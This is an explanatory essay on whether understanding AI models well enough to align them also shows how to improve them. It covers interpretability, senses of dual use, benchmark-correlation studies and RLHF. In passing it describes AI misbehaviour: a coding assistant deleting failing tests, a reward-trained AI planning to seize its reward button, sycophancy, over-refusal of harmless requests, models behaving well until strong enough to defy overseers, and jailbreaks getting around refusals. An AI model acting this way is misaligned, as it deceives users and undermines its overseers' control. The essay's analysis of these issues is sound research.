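# Does understanding an AI model well enough to align it also show how to improve it?

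## The claim and the terms it rests on

AI alignment research aims to make AI models try to do what their designers or users intend. Some researchers argue that nobody can be an expert in alignment alone, because aligning a model requires understanding it, and anyone who understands it that well also knows a good deal about how to make it more powerful or cheaper to run.

To find out why a car pulls to the left under braking, a mechanic has to know how the brakes, tyres and suspension work together, and she could use the same knowledge to make the car corner faster. She can fit a seat belt without knowing any of that. Much of the disagreement is over how much alignment work requires a similar understanding of the model and how much, like fitting a seat belt, does not.

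A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, images or predictions. Most models today learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers. They learn through *training*, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in response to examples. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from another model, which has learned to predict human preferences. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations to explain what it does and why.

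*Capabilities* are what a model can do when it tries, across many tasks. *Alignment* is how far a model tries to do what its designers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model can therefore be weak but perfectly aligned, or very strong but badly misaligned.

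### What there is to understand about a model

"Understanding" is the most ambiguous word in the claim. It can mean knowing the mechanism inside a model, how training shapes the model, or when the model fails. A researcher can know a lot about one of these and very little about the others.

Knowledge of the mechanism comes from interpretability. Researchers have found circuits, which are groups of connected network components that together do a particular job, such as working out which person in a sentence receives something. They have also found patterns of internal activity that correspond to individual people, emotions and programming concepts. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) review these results in *You Are What You Eat*. They think a network often contains a patchwork of partial programs and rules of thumb, and they warn against expecting anything as clean as ordinary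 software.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most alignment methods, including RLHF, change the data a model effectively learns from and leave the training algorithm to produce whatever internal structure fits. Two networks can fit the same data equally well but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently in situations the data did not cover. The researchers compare AI development to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions, except that AI engineers do not know the exact properties of the product in advance.

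To show how this can go wrong they borrow a result from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of how neural networks and similar systems generalise. Suppose training could settle on either of two solutions. For an idealised learner that follows Bayesian inference, each solution has a cost of approximately

*n* × *L* + *λ* × log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error on them, and *λ* measures its complexity. The learner favours the lower cost. While *n* is small, a simple solution can win despite a larger error, because its low complexity saves more than its error adds. As *n* grows, the error term grows faster than the complexity term and the accurate solution takes over. If the simple solution had an error 0.01 higher and a *λ* lower by 5, for instance, it would win until about 4,200 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues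 worry about the case where the simple solution is misaligned and the accurate one is what the developers intended. They concede that real training does not follow Bayesian inference exactly, so the formula is at best a guide to what happens in practice.

The formula also applies outside alignment. For example, it would govern whether training produces a crude rule for adding numbers or a correct method. A researcher who learned to predict and control which solution results would have a tool for both aligning models and improving them.

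Developers can learn how and when a model fails without looking inside it. They use evaluations, which are systematic tests, and red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave. One failure they look for is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training data and then pursues the wrong thing on new data. A tester can record this failure without knowing which weights caused it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that such testing cannot give assurance of safety on its own, since two networks that pass the same tests may still differ elsewhere.

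### The argument in five steps

1. Aligning a model takes knowledge of how it works.
2. That knowledge concerns the model in general, and not only its aims.
3. Whoever has the knowledge can use it to make models more capable or cheaper.
4. So the knowledge is dual use: it serves both alignment and capabilities.
5. So the skilled researcher who holds it is dual use too, and could do either job.

Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported the research but thought it entirely plausible that a better understanding of modern AI systems would help other people improve capabilities significantly. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, but expected that if it ever succeeded enough to matter, researchers would come across serious capability improvements before their work made anyone safe. He urged them to keep their work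 private before they reached that point. One reader replied that effective alignment research is powerful capability research "almost by definition". Another compared interpretability to a debugger, which helps with whatever its user wants to fix, but knew of no case in which a finding had led to improvements of any kind.

The debugger comparison supports the second step, which seems the safest of the five. A 2023 post, *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, describes models people do not understand as "harder to use, harder to improve, and riskier to rely on". The same gap in knowledge causes all three problems, so filling it should help with all three. The step is weaker for knowledge of how a model fails. A list of phrases that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions helps whoever maintains its safeguards, but it is hard to see what else that person could build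 with it.

The first step is open to doubt. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defend a strong form of it, that alignment requires a deep scientific understanding of how data shapes structure and structure shapes behaviour, but they acknowledge the opposing view that this understanding is unnecessary. RLHF gives that view some support, because developers can use it to change what a model tries to do without knowing which weights changed or why. A defender of the argument can reply that knowing how to run RLHF well is itself knowledge of how models work. But the remaining steps must then hold for knowledge of training rather than knowledge of mechanisms.

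The argument most needs evidence for its third step, the move from understanding to improvement. Someone who identifies the cause of a weakness still has to find a change that removes it and pay for the computing power to test that change at scale. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, judged that interpretability had historically had little impact on capabilities, with a few recent exceptions.

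The fifth step follows easily from the fourth when the researcher is a human expert, who carries the knowledge from one job to the next. It also has some support that does not depend on the other steps, because aligning a model and improving it may call for the same skills, whatever the researcher knows. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case about AI systems that do research. Current systems judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual reasoning and are unreliable on tasks that have no answer key. The post argues that these faults plausibly hold back both alignment research and general AI research, so fixing them for one would speed up the other. It grants that a narrower skill such as philosophy would probably help alignment more, but calls it doubtful that anyone can train a model in philosophy without improving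 its messy reasoning in general. Examples of a narrow skill advancing by a method that does not carry over to other skills would, it says, be reason to reconsider.

### What "dual use" means

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (Charlie Steiner, 2023) separates three senses of "dual use". Outside alignment, people call a technology dual use if it can by itself serve good or bad ends, as nuclear technology can supply either electricity or bombs. Within alignment, many people apply the term to any technique that advances both alignment and capabilities, which is the sense used in the five steps above. Steiner is mainly interested in a strategic sense, in which research is dual use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad future technologies. He calls a technology good if it would raise the chances of getting aligned superintelligent AI before the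 misaligned kind, given what everybody else is doing.

A finding can therefore be dual use in one sense and barely dual use in another. A method that aligns models a little better and also improves existing products by 5% advances both alignment and capabilities, but it worries Steiner less than research that helps give models a completely new ability. His strategic sense is the hardest to apply because it requires forecasting what other researchers will build next.

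Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, use the term for the danger that a government or company will apply alignment methods to censorship and manipulation. For instance, the technique that trains a model not to give out bomb-making instructions could also train it to withhold historical facts. Their worry is about who chooses a model's aims, and it would apply even if alignment research had never made any model more capable.

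Steiner also distinguishes between inherent and instrumental dual use. A method has inherent dual use if other people want it for the same thing it does for alignment. His example is RLHF, which lets developers steer a model towards preferences that are hard to write down. Alignment researchers wanted this ability, and it also makes RLHF commercially valuable. Instrumental dual use arises when a researcher works on something as a step towards alignment and others use that work for different ends. His example is robustness. An alignment plan may need a system that copes with unusual inputs, and someone with no interest in the plan can use the resulting work to make models perform well in new domains.

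To Steiner, inherent dual use seems the milder of the two, because a method that directly makes bad AI feasible by motivating it well should also work for motivating good AI. He still sees a danger that if alignment methods make it more profitable to build larger models that make plans in the real world, they could make bad AI feasible before anyone understands how to build good AI.

This distinction matters for the five steps because inherent dual use hardly needs them. Companies can profit from RLHF's effect on a model's behaviour even if it teaches nobody anything about how models work. The five steps describe something closer to instrumental dual use, in which knowledge gained for one purpose turns out to serve another. The commercial success of RLHF, the example people usually give first, is therefore weaker support for the argument than it appears. A case where alignment work taught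 researchers something that then improved models in other respects would be better support.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that alignment knowledge is capabilities knowledge may be making any of three claims. The identity claim is that alignment is itself a capability. The transfer claim is that what researchers learn by aligning models also helps them make models more capable or cheaper. The acceleration claim is that this transfer speeds up AI progress as a whole.

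Steiner endorses the identity claim, arguing that a super-smart AI that does not do what anyone wants is useless. Whether the claim holds depends heavily on the definition of alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe a common conception they call Task Reliability, under which a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Under that definition, every gain in competence at a task is a gain in alignment, so the identity claim is true but uninformative. They contrast it with Takeover Avoidance, under which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Researchers concerned about takeover may object even to work that reduces a model's false statements, because it makes the model more competent.

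The identity claim can be true while the transfer claim is false. Suppose a developer gets a model to follow instructions by collecting thousands of human ratings of its answers. The model is now more useful, and in that sense more capable, but the developer may not have learned anything that would improve its mathematics or cut its running costs.

Transfer can likewise happen without acceleration. An interpretability finding might lead to a more efficient design that other engineers would have reached a month later by trial and error, or progress at the time might depend mainly on the supply of chips. Steiner doubts that alignment researchers can count on their work making so little difference. Even if all five steps are sound, they establish only that transfer is possible, not that it affects the pace of progress.

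Alignment might also speed up capabilities without any transfer of knowledge. If aligned models sell better, the revenue can pay for larger, more capable ones. The route hardly matters to anyone worried about the time left to prepare. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that any speed-up leaves less time for work that cannot go faster, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development or building the technology to verify how others use their computing power.

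## Whether alignment and capability are one property or two

The claim that alignment is itself a capability has consequences that researchers can check, even though it can look like a dispute about words. If the two are one property, models that do well on tests of ability should also do well on tests of alignment, and a stronger model should usually be better aligned. If they are separate, a model should sometimes do well on one kind of test but not the other.

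### The case for one property

When Steiner calls alignment a type of capability, he is thinking mostly of what people want from an AI. He points out that today's systems already have something like motivations, and that they work better when people design those motivations well. If a company buys a translation program that understands both languages perfectly but writes poems instead of translating, the company has wasted its money and hardly cares whether the program lacked the skill or the right aim.

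The alignment of one component can also contribute to the capability of a larger system. Steiner's example is AutoGPT, a 2023 program that relied on the language model GPT to do the subtasks it assigned. If GPT had not followed its instructions, AutoGPT would have achieved nothing.

If alignment means competence at the task, as it does under Task Reliability, then alignment and capability are one property by definition. Developers come close to that meaning when they measure alignment by asking people which of two answers they prefer. This measure leads to the argument that training a model on human preferences makes it generally smarter, because people prefer smarter models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) include this argument in a list of intuitive arguments they distrust.

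### The case for two

A misaligned AI can still be useful. A builder who cares only about money can build a good house, and an AI with no concern for its users could be profitable as long as pursuing its own aims meant doing the work they wanted. Steiner himself describes an AI that learns from a reward it gets whenever a person presses a button. While the AI is weak, this trains it to do the tasks the person wants done, which makes it more valuable. Once it is clever enough to make plans, it plans to take control of the button, though its aim hasn't changed. If alignment and capability were one property, the AI should have become better aligned as its ability grew.

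Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, make the same separation using the old philosophical distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. Some writers use "aimability" for how easily people can direct a model towards a chosen goal, as opposed to what the model can do once it has one. Ren and colleagues also mention this term, but they think many such distinctions make no difference in practice, and that only measurement can show which ones do.

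Some people in the field think the distinction between alignment and capability suits AI systems much better than it suits research. At any given moment, a model has abilities and aims, and observers can ask about each. A research project has neither, so people classify it by its effects, which are hard to foresee because a good result often matters in several fields. Researchers also disagree about which effects would be good, and much machine learning work improves one narrow product without doing much for either alignment or general capabilities. People who hold this view prefer to sort research by other criteria.

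Both sides of the main argument can accept that alignment and capability are two properties of a model. They can still disagree about whether the two properties require separate bodies of knowledge. A doctor who understands nutrition, for example, can affect both a child's height and weight.

### Three hard cases

Alignment and capability are hardest to tell apart when a model does worse than it could. Fixing the problem may give the model a new ability, or only let it use one it already had.

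A model can know an answer but not give it. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, the model may agree, even though it answers "Canberra" when asked without the hint. Researchers call this tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer *sycophancy*. Training that removes it adds no knowledge but lets the model give answers it already knows. Another model might say "Sydney" however it was asked, and its developers would have to teach it the fact. Both models would agree with the user, but asking again without the hint would tell them apart.

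A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Making a model honest also makes it more truthful, but only as far as its knowledge allows.

A model whose weights contain a fact that no known prompt can elicit falls somewhere between the two. If capabilities are what a model can do when it tries, it is unclear what trying would mean here. A method that extracted the fact would give users information nobody could get before, which seems closer to adding an ability than to releasing one the model already had.

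A model that can do a task but refuses is easier to classify. If it refuses a harmless request because a word in it sounds violent, fixing the refusal adds no new ability. If it refuses to help with a weapon because its developers intended that, its alignment is working properly. Somebody may still get round the refusal with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions, because refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place. *Unlearning* is meant to reduce the ability itself by removing dangerous knowledge from the model.

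The remaining case is a model that does the wrong task well. A coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might quickly and cleanly delete the tests that fail. A fix would redirect abilities the assistant was already using, rather than adding or releasing any. This assumes the assistant understood that its user wanted a program that runs correctly. If it could not work that out, it lacked a skill, and the fix would have to supply it. Developers could find out by asking it what the user wanted.

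All three cases make sense only if ability and aim are separate, but each has a similar case in which the same outward behaviour has the opposite cause. Most tests record only a model's outputs, so they probably mix the two properties, and researchers can measure how much.

### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues examined which safety benchmarks, meaning standard tests of safety, mostly measure general ability. They worried about *safetywashing*, in which a developer presents a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. They tested 26 chat models, which are further trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, and 27 base models, which are not. All had open weights and most dated from 2023 or the first half of 2024, so the findings describe an earlier generation of models. The method had five steps.

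1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The scores form a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The weights form a vector, *PC₁*, the first principal component. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.
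4. They gave each model a capabilities score by multiplying its rescaled results by these weights and adding them up. For model *i* the score is (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ. Among chat models, Mixtral 8x22B came top with 4.85, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model came last with −7.56.
5. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, reversed its scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores.

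A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Four of them are one place out, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

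Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. In chat models, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
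| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about texts chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Calibration, Brier score | Confidence and accuracy together | 95.5% | 98.6% |
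| Calibration, RMS error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that seek harmful help | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility) | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% | −92.5% |

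Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities. MT-Bench matters most for the claim that alignment and capability are one property, because it tests alignment in the sense of pleasing users and ranks models much as an exam would. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between the answers of two unnamed models, had a 62.1% correlation with capabilities. Anyone who defines alignment by these tests has good grounds for calling it a capability.

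TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common false beliefs. Base models' scores on it had a 69.7% correlation with capabilities, which suggests that many wrong answers came from ignorance rather than from imitating human errors the models "knew" to be wrong. When chat models had to write their own answers, the correlation was only 32.8% if the answers were judged on truth alone, a standard that a model of any ability can meet by answering "I have no comment". It rose to 72.9% when the score also took account of whether the answers were informative.

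Scores on older robustness tests, which use misleading or garbled text, mostly reflected ability. On jailbreak tests, more capable models tended to score as less safe, and this negative correlation was far stronger in base models than in chat models. A plausible reason is that a weak base model scores as safe because it cannot write a working phishing email whatever the prompt. Chat training teaches models to refuse, which weakens the link between being able to do harm and doing it.

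In chat models, scores on the three WMDP tests, which cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, had correlations with general capability between −81.1% and −87.5%. A positive correlation was very unlikely, because the score falls as hazardous knowledge rises and stronger models generally know more. The claim that alignment and capability are one property looks weakest for misuse, where greater ability is itself the danger.

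Ren and colleagues also tested how well models follow strict instructions, which is relevant to the case of the model that does the wrong task well. On IFEval, which sets checkable instructions such as a word count, the correlation with capabilities was 57.8% in chat models. RuLES gives a model explicit rules to keep, and the correlation was 41.6% on its basic tests, 23.5% where unrelated prompts might lead the model to break a rule, and 16.1% where a user actively tried to trick it. So general ability seems to help a model understand an instruction, but to help much less with following it when something in the conversation could lead the model to break it.

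These figures come from a fairly small sample of 26 chat models. By a standard approximation, two unrelated rankings of that many models would have a correlation between about −40% and 40% in 19 cases out of 20. Eight of the models also belonged to the Qwen 1.5 family, so the sample is effectively smaller than 26. The very high and very low figures probably reflect real correlations, but a figure such as −31.4% for human-written jailbreaks might be mostly noise.

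### Two ways to score calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The table has two figures for calibration, 95.5% and 20.1%, from the same chat models answering the same MMLU questions. Here Ren and colleagues compared each measure with accuracy on those questions instead of with the capabilities score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. It splits into two terms:

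Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that level of confidence. The first term is calibration error, and its square root is the RMS error in the table. The second term shrinks as *p* approaches 1, so accurate models do well on it however good their calibration is.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time and always reports 75% confidence. It is underconfident by 15 points, yet its Brier score is about 0.11, of which 0.0225 comes from miscalibration. Choosing between them by Brier score therefore favors the model with worse calibration.

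Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in image models, with a correlation of 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for the RMS error. Their results for chat models were less consistent. On PIQA, a different set of questions, the correlation for RMS error was 47.9%, above their threshold for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they rescaled each model's confidence, a common correction. Still, calibration is the clearest case in which one score combines ability with a safety property and algebra can separate them.

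### Knowledge and propensity

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that their results on ethics differ because the tests measure different things. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is morally relevant, which is a kind of knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure *propensity*, meaning what a model tends to do. More capable models know more about ethics, but they do not necessarily behave better, and in the sycophancy test they behaved worse. The difference between knowledge and propensity matches the distinction between ability and aim.

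The researchers warn readers not to rely on the idea, because a future test of propensity could easily turn out to measure capabilities, and they say each benchmark has to be checked. Their own data supports this caution. The part of ETHICS on duties had a correlation of only 38.8% with capabilities in chat models, although it tests knowledge just as the other parts do. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −37.3% for the half in which the text leaves the answer ambiguous and 76.8% for the half in which the text settles it. BBQ includes the unambiguous half as a comparison, but developers have reported scores on it as safety results anyway.

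Researchers also appear to disagree about whether some tests measure alignment or capability. Ren and colleagues count Chatbot Arena among the alignment benchmarks, while *PropensityBench* (2025) treats the same leaderboard, now called LMArena, as a measure of general capability. GPQA's creators hoped it would help researchers study how humans can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a 2026 audit of safety benchmarks uses it as a standard of pure ability.

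### Later tests on newer models

Later studies of newer models used different tests and methods, so they are not strict replications. *PropensityBench* measures how readily a model turns to dangerous capabilities in simulated tasks, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' LMArena ratings and their safety, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *PropensityBench* concludes that making models smarter does not by itself make them safer. This supports the distinction between knowledge and propensity that Ren and colleagues cautiously drew.

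*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the audit that uses GPQA as its standard, found a more mixed picture when it compared 18 models on tests of AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. More capable models were better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read and raised fewer false alarms about safe behaviour, but they refused harmful tasks less often. The main component explained 48.7% of the variation, but it changed when Meta's models were left out, so the paper treats it as a description of these 18 models only. An earlier comparison of fewer models had shown that models good at one safety test were bad at another, but this trade-off disappeared in the larger group. Ren and colleagues' results may also depend on which 26 models they included.

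Other work suggests that there may be more than two properties. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a median correlation of only 0.22 between pairs of benchmarks and did not infer a general safety factor. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks such as deception, and no model ranked first on more than two of the risk dimensions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to test. Benchmarks for the same kind of ability ranked models similarly, but benchmarks for the same kind of safety often did not.

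Capability therefore behaves roughly like a single quantity in these tests, and safety does not. Noise in the safety tests could be part of the reason, since random error lowers correlations between scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* cautions against taking its result as proof that the tests are badly made, because safety concepts may have several dimensions. For example, a model can be honest but easy to trick, or hard to trick but power-seeking. If alignment is a set of loosely related dispositions, the claim that alignment and capability are one property could be true for some of them, such as understanding what a user wants, and false for others.

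### Do the scores measure safety at all?

Ren and colleagues show that some safety benchmarks measure capabilities, but not that the rest measure safety. As they acknowledge, a low correlation with capabilities is no evidence that a benchmark is good. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance, so a model that scores well may have problems that nobody thought to look for. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result is a pass/fail rate that ignores how bad each failure is.

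Yu and colleagues also doubt that scores correspond to harm. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. But hateful requests are more common in real conversations, and when the researchers multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests occur, the expected exposure was about six times higher for hateful content. A correlation based on refusal rates would not reflect this difference.

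A narrower criticism concerns the word "slope". Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark is most open to safetywashing if it has a high correlation with capabilities and a high slope. A reader of their forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that the methods section never explains the term. If it means the slope of a line drawn through the scores, the reader found it confusing to pair it with correlation, because the two are related. Still, it seems sound to consider how much scores change as well as how closely they track capabilities. Spearman correlations ignore the size of score differences, so a test could rank models perfectly by ability even if the best and worst differed by one point. Safety work could then easily move the score by more than years of general progress would.

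### Measuring a method instead of a model

Ren and colleagues compare finished models. Finding out whether a particular piece of safety work also improves capabilities requires comparing the same model with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed two years earlier. They use the term *capabilities externality* for a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. Suppose a researcher trying to make model A safer could produce either model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. Model B is a clear gain for safety, but the overall effect of model C is uncertain because greater capability can both prevent accidents and make misuse worse.

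One proposal is for researchers to report both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes a measure that correlates with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A method that advances the safety goal by more than it raises the capabilities measure improves the balance between safety and capabilities.

Their worked example is *anomaly detection*, in which a system flags inputs unlike those it learned from. A self-driving car might use it to detect when it can't identify what is in front of it. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models against how well those models detect anomalies, and the two rose together. Merely making a model more accurate therefore improves detection only along this trend, as would have happened anyway. Some methods raised detection well above the trend with little change in accuracy.

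Suppose, for example, that detection normally improves by half a point for each point of accuracy, and a new method raises detection by 8 points and accuracy by 1. The trend accounts for 0.5 of the 8 points, and the other 7.5 are progress on safety that would not have happened by default. If the method had raised accuracy by 16 points, the trend would account for all 8 points.

Ren and colleagues are wary of relying on researchers to keep the model fixed because, they say, such norms have a poor record. Early work on image models robust to corrupted pictures used scores that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted towards scores that did not. They prefer benchmarks that exclude general ability by design, as the RMS error does for calibration. They also recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its capabilities correlation, and that safety researchers concentrate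 on problems that making models larger will not solve.

### Why the correlations do not settle the transfer claim

A correlation across models shows that two scores rise together, but it doesn't show that what researchers learn about alignment also helps them improve capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 96.5% with capabilities scores for base models and 79.8% with MT-Bench scores for chat models. A company that trains with more computing power may get better results on both kinds of test without anyone having learned anything about alignment.

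A low or negative correlation between alignment and capability scores does not rule out that alignment research could improve capability either. Sycophancy gets worse as models grow stronger, so a test of it does not simply measure ability. But a researcher who worked out why models flatter their users might learn something general about how training shapes behaviour and use it to improve reasoning. A sycophancy benchmark would measure only the reduction in flattery.

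These correlations can miss real changes in calibration. Chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, so the extra training that makes models follow instructions seems to have made their confidence less reliable. Yet the correlation between calibration and accuracy hardly changed. Ren and colleagues could see the difference only because they compared the two groups directly, since comparing chat models with each other would not have shown it.

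Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach addresses the question more directly, because it isolates a method's effect. It still covers only the model in the experiment and the measures the researchers chose. If a safety method has no effect on accuracy today but gives another team the idea for a better training algorithm a year later, both reported numbers will look reassuring.

The biggest gap is that Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. The argument that understanding a model leads to improving it applies most directly to interpretability. To test that argument, researchers have to trace who later used particular methods and findings from safety work, and for what.

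## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main test case

RLHF's history is easier to trace than that of most alignment methods. People who worried about alignment developed it, their colleagues put it into products, and one of its main inventors has since defended it against critics who think it sped up AI progress.

### Why alignment researchers built it

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, explained in January 2023 why he had pursued it. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and a capable model might behave well until it was strong enough to act against its overseers.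 He was mainly interested in fixes for these problems, such as giving human judges AI assistants. But all the fixes involved learning from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered simulating the human feedback with an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real feedback would be more convincing. The first version of the method trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A prototype with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until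 it seemed ready for products. Some members, led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to OpenAI's products and became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

So the alignment team took the method most of the way into production itself, rather than publishing an idea for a separate group of product engineers to pick up. Christiano also says that the early language-model work required significant training infrastructure. He thinks the best argument that his team did harm is that safety-minded people helped to train language models at all, and that RLHF itself matters less. This fits the fifth step of the argument, that a skilled researcher can do either job, better than the third, that understanding a model shows how to improve it.

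### How it works

The best-known version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). They started with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. Such a model continues a text without necessarily doing what the text asks. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. They picked that prompt to illustrate the problem, but it fairly represents what they wanted to fix. Their method had three steps.

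1. Human raters wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, and the dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked them. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K* × (*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. A second model, the *reward model*, learned from these to give any answer a single score.
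3. The first model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For each pair of answers, the reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the answer the rater preferred, *y*₂ is the other one and *r* is the score. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater would prefer *y*₁.

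In an invented example, the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would change the weights much more. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

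In the reinforcement learning step, the model learns to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives answer *y*, *π*₀ is the probability that it would have done so after step 1, and *β* is a small constant. The second part is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and without the penalty training would tend to find strange ones that score well although no person would like them.

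Suppose *β* is 0.02. The reward model gives one answer a score of 2.0, and the log of the ratio is 20, which is what you get if each word of a hundred-word answer has become about 1.2 times as likely. Its final score is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. Another answer scores 2.3, but the log of its ratio is 50, so its final score is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3. Training favours the first answer even though the reward model scores the second higher.

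The final version, InstructGPT, also had a third term, which rewarded the model for continuing to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues added it because the model had become worse at some standard tests.

### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors to write, rank and judge answers. The test prompts came from OpenAI customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

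Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. Raters who had not worked on the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

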